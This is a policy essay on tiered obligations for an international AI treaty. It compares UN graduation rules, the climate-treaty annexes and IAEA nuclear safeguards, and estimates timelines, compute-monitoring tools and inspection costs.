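The UN has a long record of graduating states from its category of least developed countries. States in the category get duty-free access to many export markets and other special help, which they lose as they become better off. The graduation rule has seven parts, and an AI treaty would need its own version of each. The table is based on the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024).

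| Part | What it settles | The UN's rule for least developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What a state must reach | Set levels on two of three measures (income per person, health and education, resilience to shocks) at two reviews in a row, or three times the usual income level |
| Data | Which figures count | Regularly updated indicators that exist for all developing countries |
| Reviewing body | Who decides | A committee of 24 experts recommends every three years, the Economic and Social Council endorses, and the General Assembly sets the date |
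| Notice | How long the state has to prepare | Normally three years |
| Phase-in | How quickly its treatment changes | Trading partners and donors may extend benefits for a time afterwards |
| Appeal | How it can object | No formal appeal, but the government gives its views before the committee decides |
| Way back down | How it can return | At once, if it does badly enough on all three measures and agrees to rejoin |

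The rule favours lighter treatment at almost every step. A country enters the category immediately and only with its consent, while leaving takes at least six years from the first qualifying review. The committee deliberately made the two processes unequal so that short-term changes would not move countries in and out. This suits development aid, because a country that keeps its trade benefits too long costs its partners a little, while losing them too early may hurt it badly.

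An AI treaty should move states up quickly and down slowly, because leaving a state in the lower tier too long is worse than promoting it too early. A state left there too long may host a dangerous training run without inspectors, while promoting it too early mainly wastes some officials' time.

### How countries leave the poorest group

The least developed country category began in 1971 with 25 countries and later grew to 50 (United Nations, 2024). Only nine have graduated. The United Nations' *Countries approaching graduation and already graduated* page lists eight, from Botswana in 1994 to São Tomé and Príncipe in 2024. Laos followed on 24 November 2026 (WTO, 2026).

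Graduation usually takes longer than six years because three bodies can delay it. The expert committee considers evidence besides the scores, the Economic and Social Council can put off acting on the committee's advice, and the General Assembly can extend the preparation period. The United Nations' *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions* lists many such delays. The committee found Vanuatu eligible in 2006, 2009 and 2012, but Vanuatu did not leave until 2020. Even Laos, which left on the date the General Assembly had set, took eight years from its first qualifying review because of an extended preparation period during the pandemic.

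Tuvalu has waited longest. The committee recommended its graduation in 2012, and the Council has postponed a decision after every review since. Tuvalu is far above the thresholds for income and for health and education, but it is extremely vulnerable to climate change and other shocks, so there is a reasonable case for keeping its benefits. But that is an argument about the criteria, and governments have responded by repeatedly making exceptions.

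Delay probably helped Angola. The General Assembly planned its graduation for February 2021, then allowed three more years, then postponed it again. At the 2024 review, Angola no longer met the criteria. The United Nations' *Angola graduation status* page explains that the process will restart only when Angola qualifies again. If Angola had graduated on the original date, it would have lost its benefits shortly before its scores fell.

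Bangladesh is a better test of whether governments will enforce the rule. It first qualified in 2018 and was due to leave in November 2026, well past all three thresholds. LightCastle Partners (2026), a Bangladeshi consultancy, puts the country's income per person at $2,921, compared with a threshold of $1,346. A new government took office in February 2026 and asked the next day for three more years. Exporters had been pressing for a delay because graduation threatened their duty-free access to European markets.

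The expert committee thought a shorter extension would serve Bangladesh better, although it noted that all five earlier extensions had been for three years (The Financial Express, *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral*, 2026). On 29 October the General Assembly granted the full three years to Bangladesh and Nepal. No country objected, and Bangladesh's foreign minister was presiding over the Assembly (bdnews24.com, *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years*, 2026). If Bangladesh leaves on the new date, its graduation will have taken 11 years.

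Nepal had a stronger case than Bangladesh, but both countries got the same extension. Nepal's government cited weak growth and the effects of conflict in West Asia, and officials feared job losses of up to 35% in productive sectors, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026).

Other governments had little reason to refuse an extension, since it did each of them little harm and a refusal would have offended two countries. In an AI treaty, a delay could endanger everyone, but diplomats might still treat it as a courtesy. They could reasonably give a struggling state more time to pay its budget contribution, but they should have no power to postpone inspections or the rules on large training runs.

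### How states have moved between the climate lists

The climate convention has no threshold for graduation, so a state changes lists only through an amendment. However, a state outside Annex I can send a notice volunteering for that list's duties to limit emissions.

Badanova (2025), a climate lawyer, counts four amendments to the annexes. The parties added six European states to Annex I in 1997, partly to replace Czechoslovakia. In 2001 they removed Türkiye from Annex II, the list of states that must provide finance. They added Malta to Annex I in 2009 and Cyprus in 2011, after both had joined the European Union and asked for the change. No state moved up because its emissions or income had passed a set level. South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia became rich but stayed outside both lists.

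Türkiye has spent most of its time under the convention trying to move to a tier with fewer obligations. It joined in 2004, after leaving Annex II, and in 2021 asked to leave Annex I too. In the UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021), its government pointed out that four countries had joined the OECD after 1992 without entering Annex I, and that half of the ten largest emitters were outside the list. In 1992 Türkiye had emitted 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, against an Annex I average of 14.37. It wanted the same access to climate finance as countries with similar incomes. This was a good argument about fairness, but the convention had no test for deciding whether Türkiye belonged in Annex I, and the parties had still not removed it by 2025.

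A government may be willing to move up but lack the officials to do the extra work. Kazakhstan volunteered to move up in a notice sent in March 2000, and became an Annex I party for the purposes of the Kyoto Protocol in 2009, when the protocol took effect for it. It stayed outside Annex I under the convention itself, as the UNFCCC's *Proposal from Kazakhstan to amend Annex B to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012) explains. The protocol's compliance committee found Kazakhstan in breach of its reporting duties in 2019 and again in January 2021, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision on the Questions of Implementation with Respect to Kazakhstan* (2023). Among other failures, Kazakhstan had not set up the national registry that records a country's emission allowances.

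Belarus was willing too, but other governments had to agree. It had no target in the original protocol, so in 2006 the parties adopted an amendment requiring it to cut emissions by 8% from 1990 levels. The amendment needs acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, about 144, and the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* page lists 30 acceptances. In 2007 Belarus asked to start preparing before the amendment took effect, but the parties only "took note" of the request, according to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions on the proposal from Belarus* (2007). The target covered 2008 to 2012, so it has long been pointless. Some governments may have hesitated because Belarus would have added to the surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air", that other former communist countries could sell.

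Even an amendment with broad support can take too long to enter into force. The Doha Amendment set Kyoto targets for 2013 to 2020 and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. If an AI treaty required an amendment each time a state moved up a tier, the state could easily train several generations of models before the amendment took effect.

### Newly rich states and the climate bill

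The Paris Agreement has no lists of countries to amend. It encourages developing countries to move over time towards emissions targets that cover their whole economies, and each government decides when it is ready. This voluntary form of graduation has had some success. In September 2025 China announced its first absolute target of this kind, to cut net emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035.

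It has worked less well for climate finance. Article 9 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide it and only encourages others to do so. Since the agreement doesn't define "developed", governments disagree about who has the duty. In the climate case before the International Court of Justice, Argentina argued that the convention's original lists still applied. South Africa said that a country takes on the duty if and when it identifies itself as developed. Japan argued that the division of duties had to change as countries changed.

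The Court agreed that a country's status can change but gave no procedure for changing it. Badanova asks whether it should happen through an amendment, by self-declaration or automatically. Developed countries must publish forecasts of their climate finance every two years, so a change of status could impose or remove that duty. The Green Climate Fund supports only countries outside Annex I, and it is unclear whether an Annex I country that became poorer could now apply.

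The dispute was central to the 2024 climate conference in Baku, where governments had to agree on a new finance goal. Developed countries wanted China and rich Gulf states to share the duty. Switzerland and Canada proposed using income and emissions to decide who should contribute. Developing countries defended the existing division. The parties settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and a wider aim of $1.3 trillion from all sources. Daily Sabah's *COP31 in Türkiye seen as opportunity to revive climate action* describes the smaller sum as public finance, but the decision also lets private money count towards it.

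Under the decision, developing countries may contribute voluntarily without changing their status. China could therefore keep giving money without accepting a duty to do so. This was a sensible way to get an agreement, but it left the recipients unable to rely on Chinese money. A similar compromise might be tolerable for an AI treaty's training budget. It would be useless for inspections, because a state that accepts inspectors voluntarily can send them home.

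### Nuclear states without a tier

The upper tier of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been closed since 1967, which leaves out four nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, and Pakistan carried out its own tests a few weeks later. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, though other governments and outside experts widely believe it does. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not brought inspectors back.

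Governments eventually made a special arrangement for India. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group generally refused to supply reactors or fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless they put all their nuclear material under international inspection. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, its 45 members exempted India. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt on testing, but its weapons programme went on without inspection.

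The exemption brought more Indian reactors under supervision than a refusal would have. But India kept its nuclear weapons and still got much of the access to nuclear trade that the treaty promises to states without them. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, so the deal also looked like a favour to an American partner.

An AI treaty might face the same problem if a state developed a frontier model outside it. The state should be able to join, but only if it accepts every upper-tier duty and stops any work the treaty forbids. If the treaty didn't already provide this entry route, its members would probably have to negotiate one after the state had developed the model, when that state had the most leverage.

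### Incentives around the line

A state near a cut-off has the same reason as a bank to stay just below it. It could also move chips to a neighbour before the count and bring them back later. Some banks had been shrinking their balance sheets around the reporting date, so in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring large banks on average figures for the year. An AI treaty should likewise use a state's highest or average amount of compute over the year.

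Governments may also delay reporting their data. In the UN's early decades, missing figures kept poor countries such as Angola and Kiribati out of the least developed category for a time, so these countries had good reason to supply the data. Under an AI treaty, missing figures would keep a state out of the tier with heavier duties, so it might report late to avoid them. The rule should presume that a state has crossed the threshold if its report is more than a few weeks late.

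Companies could add to the pressure. If a cloud company threatened to build its next site in a lower-tier country, the government might ask to delay its own move to a higher tier in order to keep the investment.

Where promotion brings power, the existing members of the upper tier may try to keep a rival out. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The group decides by consensus, and China, which had accepted the 2008 exemption, led the opposition, arguing that India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument was serious, but China also had an obvious interest in limiting India's influence. If the members of an AI council had to approve each promotion, they could block a competitor from voting, which would also leave it uninspected. A state's new duties should therefore begin whether or not the council offers it a seat.

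Prestige may work against some of these incentives. Zimbabwe met the criteria for the least developed category at five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and declined to join each time, despite the benefits. Some governments might similarly want the status of being in the top tier of an AI treaty, but the treaty shouldn't depend on that to get inspectors into data centres.

### Six years is too slow

Suppose the upper tier starts at 50,000 H100-equivalents and a state has 10,000, one fifth of the threshold. Stanford's estimate that the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year implies a doubling about every seven months. If the state keeps pace, it crosses the threshold in

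7 × log₂(5) ≈ 16 months.

Under the UN's timetable for the least developed countries, a state that crossed the line just before a review would have its second review three years later, and its new duties would start after three more years of preparation. That makes six years. If it crossed just after a review, it would wait almost three years longer, or about nine in all. More generally, if reviews take place every R years, a state must qualify k times in a row, and the notice period is N years, then

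delay = between (k − 1)R + N and kR + N.

If the state kept doubling every seven months, it would be at about 1,250 times the threshold after six years and about 44,000 times after nine. Growth would surely slow before then, but the result would be absurd even at a small fraction of that rate. If the state instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter does, it would take 21 months to cross the threshold. The delay after crossing would still be six to nine years, because it depends only on the calendar.

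In practice, computing capacity also grows in large steps. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. One average giant data centre, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, would take the state in the example from one fifth of the threshold to more than four times it, perhaps before its parliament had debated a licensing law. The state could then complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP every two weeks, or more than 150 in six years.

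Finke uses these construction times to recommend four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty. With a longer notice period, a member might remain bound while an outsider built enough computing power to catch up. The same reasoning applies to moving a state up a tier. If the procedure takes longer than building a data centre, the new site may be training models before the host state has any of the corresponding duties.

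### Three ways to promote states faster

The table compares the UN's timetable with three faster rules, assuming smooth growth with a doubling every seven months. The review and notice periods for the faster rules are illustrative.

| Rule | When the new duties begin | Compute by then, relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two three-yearly reviews and three years' notice | 6 to 9 years after crossing | 1,250 to 44,000 times |
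| Automatic promotion after a quarterly count, with a month's notice | 1 to 4 months after crossing | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Duties triggered by construction plans | Before the new chips operate | Still below it |
| A provisional tier while experts check the figures | Within days of a credible finding | Just above it, if the finding is prompt |

With automatic promotion, a state that crossed the threshold would move up on a fixed date without a vote. Nobody could grant it a delay like the three more years Bangladesh asked for. The main risk is bad data, so a state should be able to appeal to an independent panel, but only over whether the figure is right. Its new duties would apply while the panel decided, because otherwise any government could delay them by appealing.

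The UN's requirement of two qualifying reviews would add little to this rule. Two reviews make sense for incomes, which can fall after a bad harvest or a drop in oil prices, as Angola's experience suggests. A country's stock of AI chips is much less likely to shrink by accident, so one reliable count should be enough.

Even automatic promotion takes effect only after a state's capabilities have grown. A large site that opened the day after a quarterly count could operate for four months before the heavier duties began, long enough for eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Construction plans give earlier warning, because a developer needs land, a power supply and a very large chip order before it can train at that scale. The host government usually has to approve at least one of these.

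The International Atomic Energy Agency made a similar change in 1992. States previously had to give it the design of a new nuclear facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the agency's board asked for the information as soon as a government decided to build. Iran stopped applying the new rule in 2007, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building inside a mountain near Qom. An early-notice duty therefore works best when someone else can check compliance. For AI, chip exporters could report large orders to the treaty body, which would compare them with the host state's construction notices.

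A company can also cross the threshold by replacing the old chips in an existing building, so the trigger should include chip orders as well as building permits. However, many announced data centres are never finished, and a state should not have to pay upper-tier contributions for one that has not been built. An announcement should therefore trigger only the duties to prepare a licensing law and share the design. The remaining duties should start when the chips arrive.

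A provisional tier would cover states that seem to have reached a higher tier but dispute the figures. The technical body could place a state there on credible evidence, such as shipping records or satellite images of a new site. The state would immediately have to report its chips, admit inspectors and stop any unlicensed training run above the threshold. More burdensome duties would wait for a final decision. Rivals could misuse the procedure to inspect one another's data centres, so a complaint from another government should not be enough to justify a placement, and the placement should lapse after, say, six months unless the technical body confirms it.

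The Kyoto Protocol is a partial precedent for provisional duties. Before the Doha Amendment took effect, the parties agreed to carry out its commitments in line with their national laws. Most of the useful work therefore took place before the amendment was legally binding. But Kazakhstan reported under this arrangement and still failed to set up its registry, so provisional duties need practical help as well as a deadline.

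The three methods work best together. Construction plans or chip orders would trigger preparation, the arrival of the chips would automatically move the state up a tier, and the provisional tier would cover hidden or disputed sites. The treaty body could also send trainers once a state reached one fifth of the threshold. At the growth rate in the example, officials would then have 16 months to prepare. A company that wanted to build faster would have to keep its new chips switched off until the government was ready to supervise them.

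Moving down a tier should take longer than moving up. The International Monetary Fund uses separate income thresholds for entering and leaving its cheapest loan program, so that countries near a threshold don't repeatedly gain and lose eligibility. Under a 2024 handbook, a country could qualify with an income per person of up to $1,315 but would not normally graduate until it passed $2,945. An AI treaty could move a state up a tier at 50,000 H100-equivalents and let it move down only after it had spent two years below 40,000 and proved where the missing chips had gone. If dangerous model weights remained in the country, the state would still have to protect them, however few chips it had left.

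## Matching inspection and reporting to each tier

A rule that moves a state up a tier at 50,000 chips works only if someone can count the chips. Counting them equally closely everywhere would waste inspectors' time in countries with no data centres. But if inspectors never checked those countries, they would not know when a company built a data centre there. Nuclear inspectors have worked under rules that differ between countries for more than 50 years, and one of the less strict arrangements proved much too weak.

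### How nuclear inspection differs between states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, which are declarations, measurements and inspections, to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Every state without nuclear weapons that is party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state gives the agency an initial report of its nuclear material and then reports any changes, and inspectors verify both. The agreement covers all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, including any it controls abroad.

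A government could report honestly on every plant it had declared and still run a secret one. After Iraq did roughly that, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Under its "complementary access", inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. States choose whether to accept the protocol. Without it, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

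The table combines the IAEA summary for 2024 with a breakdown by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| Arrangement | States in 2024 | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | All nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75; declared material was in 61; no conclusion for 1 |
| Comprehensive agreement alone | 45 | Declared material was in peaceful use in 31; no conclusion for 14 |
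| Voluntary offers by the five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at a few selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The listed material and facilities stayed in peaceful use |

In its report for 2025, the agency again reached the full conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had both agreements, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Guinea and Somalia brought both agreements into force in 2026. States that earn the full conclusion usually get fewer routine inspections because the agency is more confident that they have no secret plant that could use diverted material. An AI treaty could similarly offer fewer visits to declared data centres in return for wider access to the rest of the country.

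The IAEA reported that its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023 and carried out 3,136 verifications. It also maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and bought 1,768 commercial satellite images. In 2024 the number of verifications rose slightly to more than 3,150, at over 1,380 places (IAEA). Spending on nuclear verification came to about €190 million in 2023, including voluntary contributions. That works out at

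€190.2 million / 14,302 ≈ €13,300

for each day in the field, with the cost of laboratories and head-office analysts included.

Strong inspection rights do not guarantee access. In 2023 Iran let the IAEA install cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but did not give it the recordings. Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. For 2025 the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. An AI treaty should settle in advance what happens when a state shuts inspectors out, because a dangerous training run can finish while diplomats are still discussing the refusal.

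### Planning inspections for each state

The number of visits varies even among states with the same type of agreement. IAEA staff work out the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long each route would take and set a goal for detecting it. Then they choose the inspections, samples and satellite images that would meet the goal at the least cost. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes three classes of route: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Staff give more attention to shorter routes and to those that use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

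Russia and some other governments objected to this approach when the agency explained it in the early 2010s, because they feared that officials would be lenient with friendly countries. The agency has since standardised the method. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, helped it define a model secret facility with fixed processing times, so that analysts make the same assumptions about every state. The revised method led to the same number of visits or fewer for almost all states. The agency calls this differentiating between states "without discrimination", which seems a fair description so long as outsiders can check the assumptions.

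An AI treaty could use the same method inside each tier. The tier would determine what inspectors may do, and the plan would determine how often they do it. But the time classes would need to be far shorter than the nuclear ones. A giant data centre can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, while a state without one would first need at least four months to build one. On the nuclear scale both would count as "near term". Classes of under a month, one month to a year, and over a year would separate them. Analysts would also need to redo the estimates every few months.

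### What Saudi Arabia's light tier left unseen

About half of all states with safeguards agreements have little or no nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers these states a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine procedures to spare them unnecessary paperwork. In June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with agreements had such a protocol.

The original 1974 text suspended too much. A state could hold up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, for example, without giving the agency an initial inventory. The agency had no right to carry out inspections, or to demand early design information about a plant under construction, until the state exceeded the limits or was about to put nuclear material into a facility. The state itself was the main source of information about whether it still qualified.

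In 2005 the agency's board called the protocol a weakness in the system and revised it. The new text requires an initial inventory, restores the agency's right to inspect, and excludes any state that has or plans a nuclear facility. But states already using the old text moved to the new one only if their governments agreed, and twenty years later 13 still had not done so.

Saudi Arabia was the most worrying case. The board approved its protocol in June 2005, three months before revising the text, and the country kept the old version until 2024. Meanwhile, it was building a small research reactor in Riyadh and planning nuclear power stations. Its crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear weapon as soon as possible if Iran did. Throughout this period, inspectors could look at the reactor or count the country's uranium only if the government let them.

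No public evidence shows that Saudi Arabia hid any material, but the agency had no right to check. Its statement for 2023 still listed Saudi Arabia among the states whose declared material had stayed in peaceful use, which meant very little for a country that did not have to declare an inventory. The agency has since stopped drawing conclusions for states on the old text, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in the second half of 2024.

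For AI, a light tier can safely reduce how often a state reports and how many visits it receives, but it should never suspend the first count of chips or the right to visit. The 2005 text is also a precedent for ending light treatment as soon as somebody plans a large site. The treaty should let the parties tighten the light tier for all its members at once, because if each government had to agree separately, those with something to hide would take the longest to agree.

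### Flexible reporting under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has the same reporting rules for all parties, but lets developing countries decide which rules they can't yet meet. Governments agreed on the details in Katowice, Poland, in 2018. Parties report every two years on their emissions and their progress towards their targets, and outside experts review the reports, but the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

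A developing country that needs flexibility "in the light of its capacities" can use it only where the rules allow it.

| Subject | Standard rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases covered | Seven | At least three |
| Most recent year of data | No more than two years before the report | No more than three years before |
| Annual figures | Every year since 1990 | Every year since 2020, plus the base year of the country's target |

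A country that uses flexibility must name each rule it applies to, explain what the country lacks, and estimate when it will catch up. This is better than the WTO's self-declared status because a government has to give a reason for each exception and set itself a date. But the expert reviewers are not allowed to question whether the country needs the exception, and nothing happens if it misses the date.

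That flexibility is acceptable for greenhouse gases, since a missing figure for an industrial gas in Malawi will hardly change the world total. It would also suit routine AI reports, such as how many chips each ministry or university owns. But a government that can ask for an extra year to report whether a large data centre exists can hide a site for a year, so every state should report this on the same date and reviewers should be free to challenge the answer.

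### Why AI inspection would fall on the leaders

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the least inspection in the most heavily armed states. Under their voluntary offers, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states give the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and it picks a few to inspect. In 2023 it inspected ten across the five countries, out of more than 1,300 places worldwide. IAEA officials choose a facility because inspecting it would satisfy another agreement, give them practice with new equipment, or save the cost of checking exported fuel when it arrives. They are not checking whether the state makes nuclear weapons, because that is already known and the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits it.

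An AI treaty that limits frontier training would reverse this. Most inspectors would work in the United States and China, two countries that spy on each other, and would visit the companies with the most valuable secrets. An American official would reasonably worry that a Chinese inspector might learn how a leading developer trains its models, and a Chinese official would worry about Americans mapping the country's chip supply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty relies heavily on inspection, lists leaks of sensitive information among the draft's drawbacks.

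Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the early 1980s, countries that enriched uranium in centrifuges wanted to keep the machines' design secret from commercial rivals and would-be bomb makers. They agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency visit the centrifuge halls at short notice, under conditions that allowed inspectors to look for signs of weapons-grade production without studying the machines closely.

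How much an AI inspector has to see depends on the rule. For a cap on installed compute, inspectors only need to count the chips and check that none have left. For a cap on training compute, they also need to know how the chips spent their time, but they don't need to read the model's weights. A rule based on capability is the most intrusive because somebody must test the model itself. The secrecy problem is one more reason to have national institutes do this testing while foreign inspectors check only hardware and records. The foreign inspectors would then have to trust the institutes' results or repeat a sample of the tests under supervision.

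### Inspecting data centres or certifying governments

The institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the more demanding system of the two main proposals. Each party would locate and register the AI chips in its territory, then consolidate all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents in declared sites that the treaty's technical body could monitor. A party would have to give 14 days' notice before transferring chips so that the body could update its register and watch the move. At the declared sites, the body would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

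Verification would not depend on the parties' honesty. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity data and whistleblower reports. The United States and China could also check each other independently, which is wise because neither government would rely only on an international body's assurance.

The rules are the same for all parties, but their practical effects would differ greatly. The United States would have to open dozens of enormous sites to inspection, though its chips are already concentrated there. A poorer state might have 20 H100s in a university basement and would have to move them or arrange monitoring for one room. By the earlier method, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training, so the cut-off leaves a wide margin. For a lower tier, a register and an occasional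 visit would give most of the same protection without moving any chips, at least until the compute needed for a dangerous model falls much further.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting data centres. Each state would license and monitor its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's laws and regulators met a common minimum standard. The proposal is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how states oversee their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how states deal with money laundering.

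Certified states would ban imports from uncertified states if the goods contain AI at any stage of the supply chain. They could also refuse to export AI chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually making these trade bans a condition of certification itself, so a government that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certification. Punishing a violator, which normally requires states to act together, would become the default, and states would have to coordinate to avoid it.

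Only domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so frontier states could keep foreign officials away from their developers' secrets. States with few specialists could instead ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. This makes the proposal attractive to both the most and least capable states.

Certification is weakest in the top tier. An audit of a regulator shows whether it has enough staff and powers, but not whether it ignored one particular training run for reasons of national advantage. Importers would also find it very hard to decertify the United States, because they would have to give up products their own companies use every day. And the proposal leaves out military AI, which Trager and colleagues want to govern separately because they expect arms control to be slower. Certification is therefore a good way to supervise lower- and middle-tier states whose regulators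 have no frontier developer to protect, but in the top tier foreign inspectors need to be able to count the chips themselves.

### Which tools are ready

Some proposals assume that chips will one day report on their own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware tools for checking or enforcing limits on AI and rated each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Five of the tools monitor how people use computing power.

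| Tool | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Now with a cooperative operator; near-term otherwise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Near-term |
| Electricity and heat monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Now for rough detection; near-term for picking out AI |
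| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |

The last tool, secure metering, would be the most useful for a treaty and is the furthest from ready. H100s already have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an inspector could not rely on them if the owner wanted to mislead. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If work began today, the meters would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A five-year agreement of the kind Finke proposes, signed next year, could expire before the meters were in general use. Other tools that a treaty would need most, such as cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, are also among the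 least mature.

Even the available tools give less certainty than their ratings might suggest. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will flag 950 of the real training runs, along with 5% of the other 99,000 jobs:

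950 / (950 + 4,950) ≈ 16%.

So about five out of six alarms would be false. Such software can help inspectors decide which records to read first, but a treaty body should not accuse anyone based on its alarms.

Ansari argues that the metering equipment should make tampering evident, as the IAEA's equipment does, because no device can fully resist a determined state. A broken seal doesn't prove that a data centre ran a forbidden job, but it gives inspectors a reason to ask questions while the chips are still there. This standard is realistic for the top tier if people are on site to notice a broken seal. Until the meters are available, the most capable states will have to accept resident inspectors, who are slower and more intrusive.

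### Showing that no large site exists

Even if a state in the lowest tier thinks it has nothing to report, the other parties need to know whether that is true, because a ban on dangerous training fails if one hidden site escapes it. The state's tier also depends on whether it has anything to report. A government that has never made a declaration might be concealing a site or might not know about one, since a foreign company could have leased a warehouse without telling any ministry what it put inside.

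Nobody can prove that a country has no forbidden computers, but showing that it has no enormous ones is fairly easy. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The table shows the power each training run would need if it lasted 100 days.

| Training compute | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW |

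In a country whose grid supplies 200 MW, a 41 MW customer would use a fifth of the electricity, and the grid operator would know its name and address. If the treaty required a list of every connection above 5 MW, most small countries could probably produce one from billing records in a few days. A site just below that level would have about 3,600 H100s and need more than two years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Newer chips do more computation per kilowatt, which might cut that to about a year, so the reporting level would have to fall as chips improve.

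The treaty body could compare the list with three other kinds of evidence:

- sales records from chip makers, which show how many chips went to buyers in the country
- satellite images, including infrared ones that show waste heat from sites without a grid connection
- a visit to any large site whose purpose is unclear.

The visits matter because power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring raises a false alarm. A smelter or a cryptocurrency mine would also appear on the list, but an inspector could usually identify it in an afternoon.

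Inspectors can learn little about small sites from this evidence. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, which is about as much as a large supermarket uses. If better algorithms bring dangerous training down to a few hundred chips, electricity records will no longer be enough, and the treaty will have to depend much more on tracking chips from the factory. Starting a chip register while dangerous runs still need tens of thousands of chips would give inspectors several years of sales records by then.

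A government may also object to foreign officials examining its power grid or asking to enter a military base. The treaty could limit visits to sites above the reporting level and let the state cover equipment unrelated to computing. It should not let a state refuse all visits, which the old small quantities protocol in effect allowed.

### What the checks would cost

The nuclear agency's cost of €13,300 per day in the field allows a rough estimate of inspection costs. Sending two inspectors to each lower-tier state for four days every two years would cost an average of about €53,000 a year per state, or €8 million for 150 states. Sending three inspectors to a middle-tier state for four week-long visits a year would cost about €1.1 million. Keeping four inspectors at a giant data centre year-round would cost about €19 million.

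With resident teams at 60 giant sites, the total would be nearly €1.2 billion, about six times what the IAEA spends on safeguards. This is still small compared with the cost of the sites. At an illustrative $25,000 per chip, 200,000 H100s cost $5 billion, and a resident team would add about 0.4% of that each year. The teams might cost less than this because resident inspectors travel less than the IAEA's, or more because AI specialists earn much higher salaries.

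All parties would report serious incidents at once, whatever their tier. The other duties could vary as follows.

| Tier | Reporting | Inspection | Approximate inspection cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | A yearly chip count, even if it is zero; a list of the largest electricity connections; notice of any planned large site | Satellite checks; two inspectors for four days every two years; short-notice visits if the evidence conflicts | €53,000 per state |
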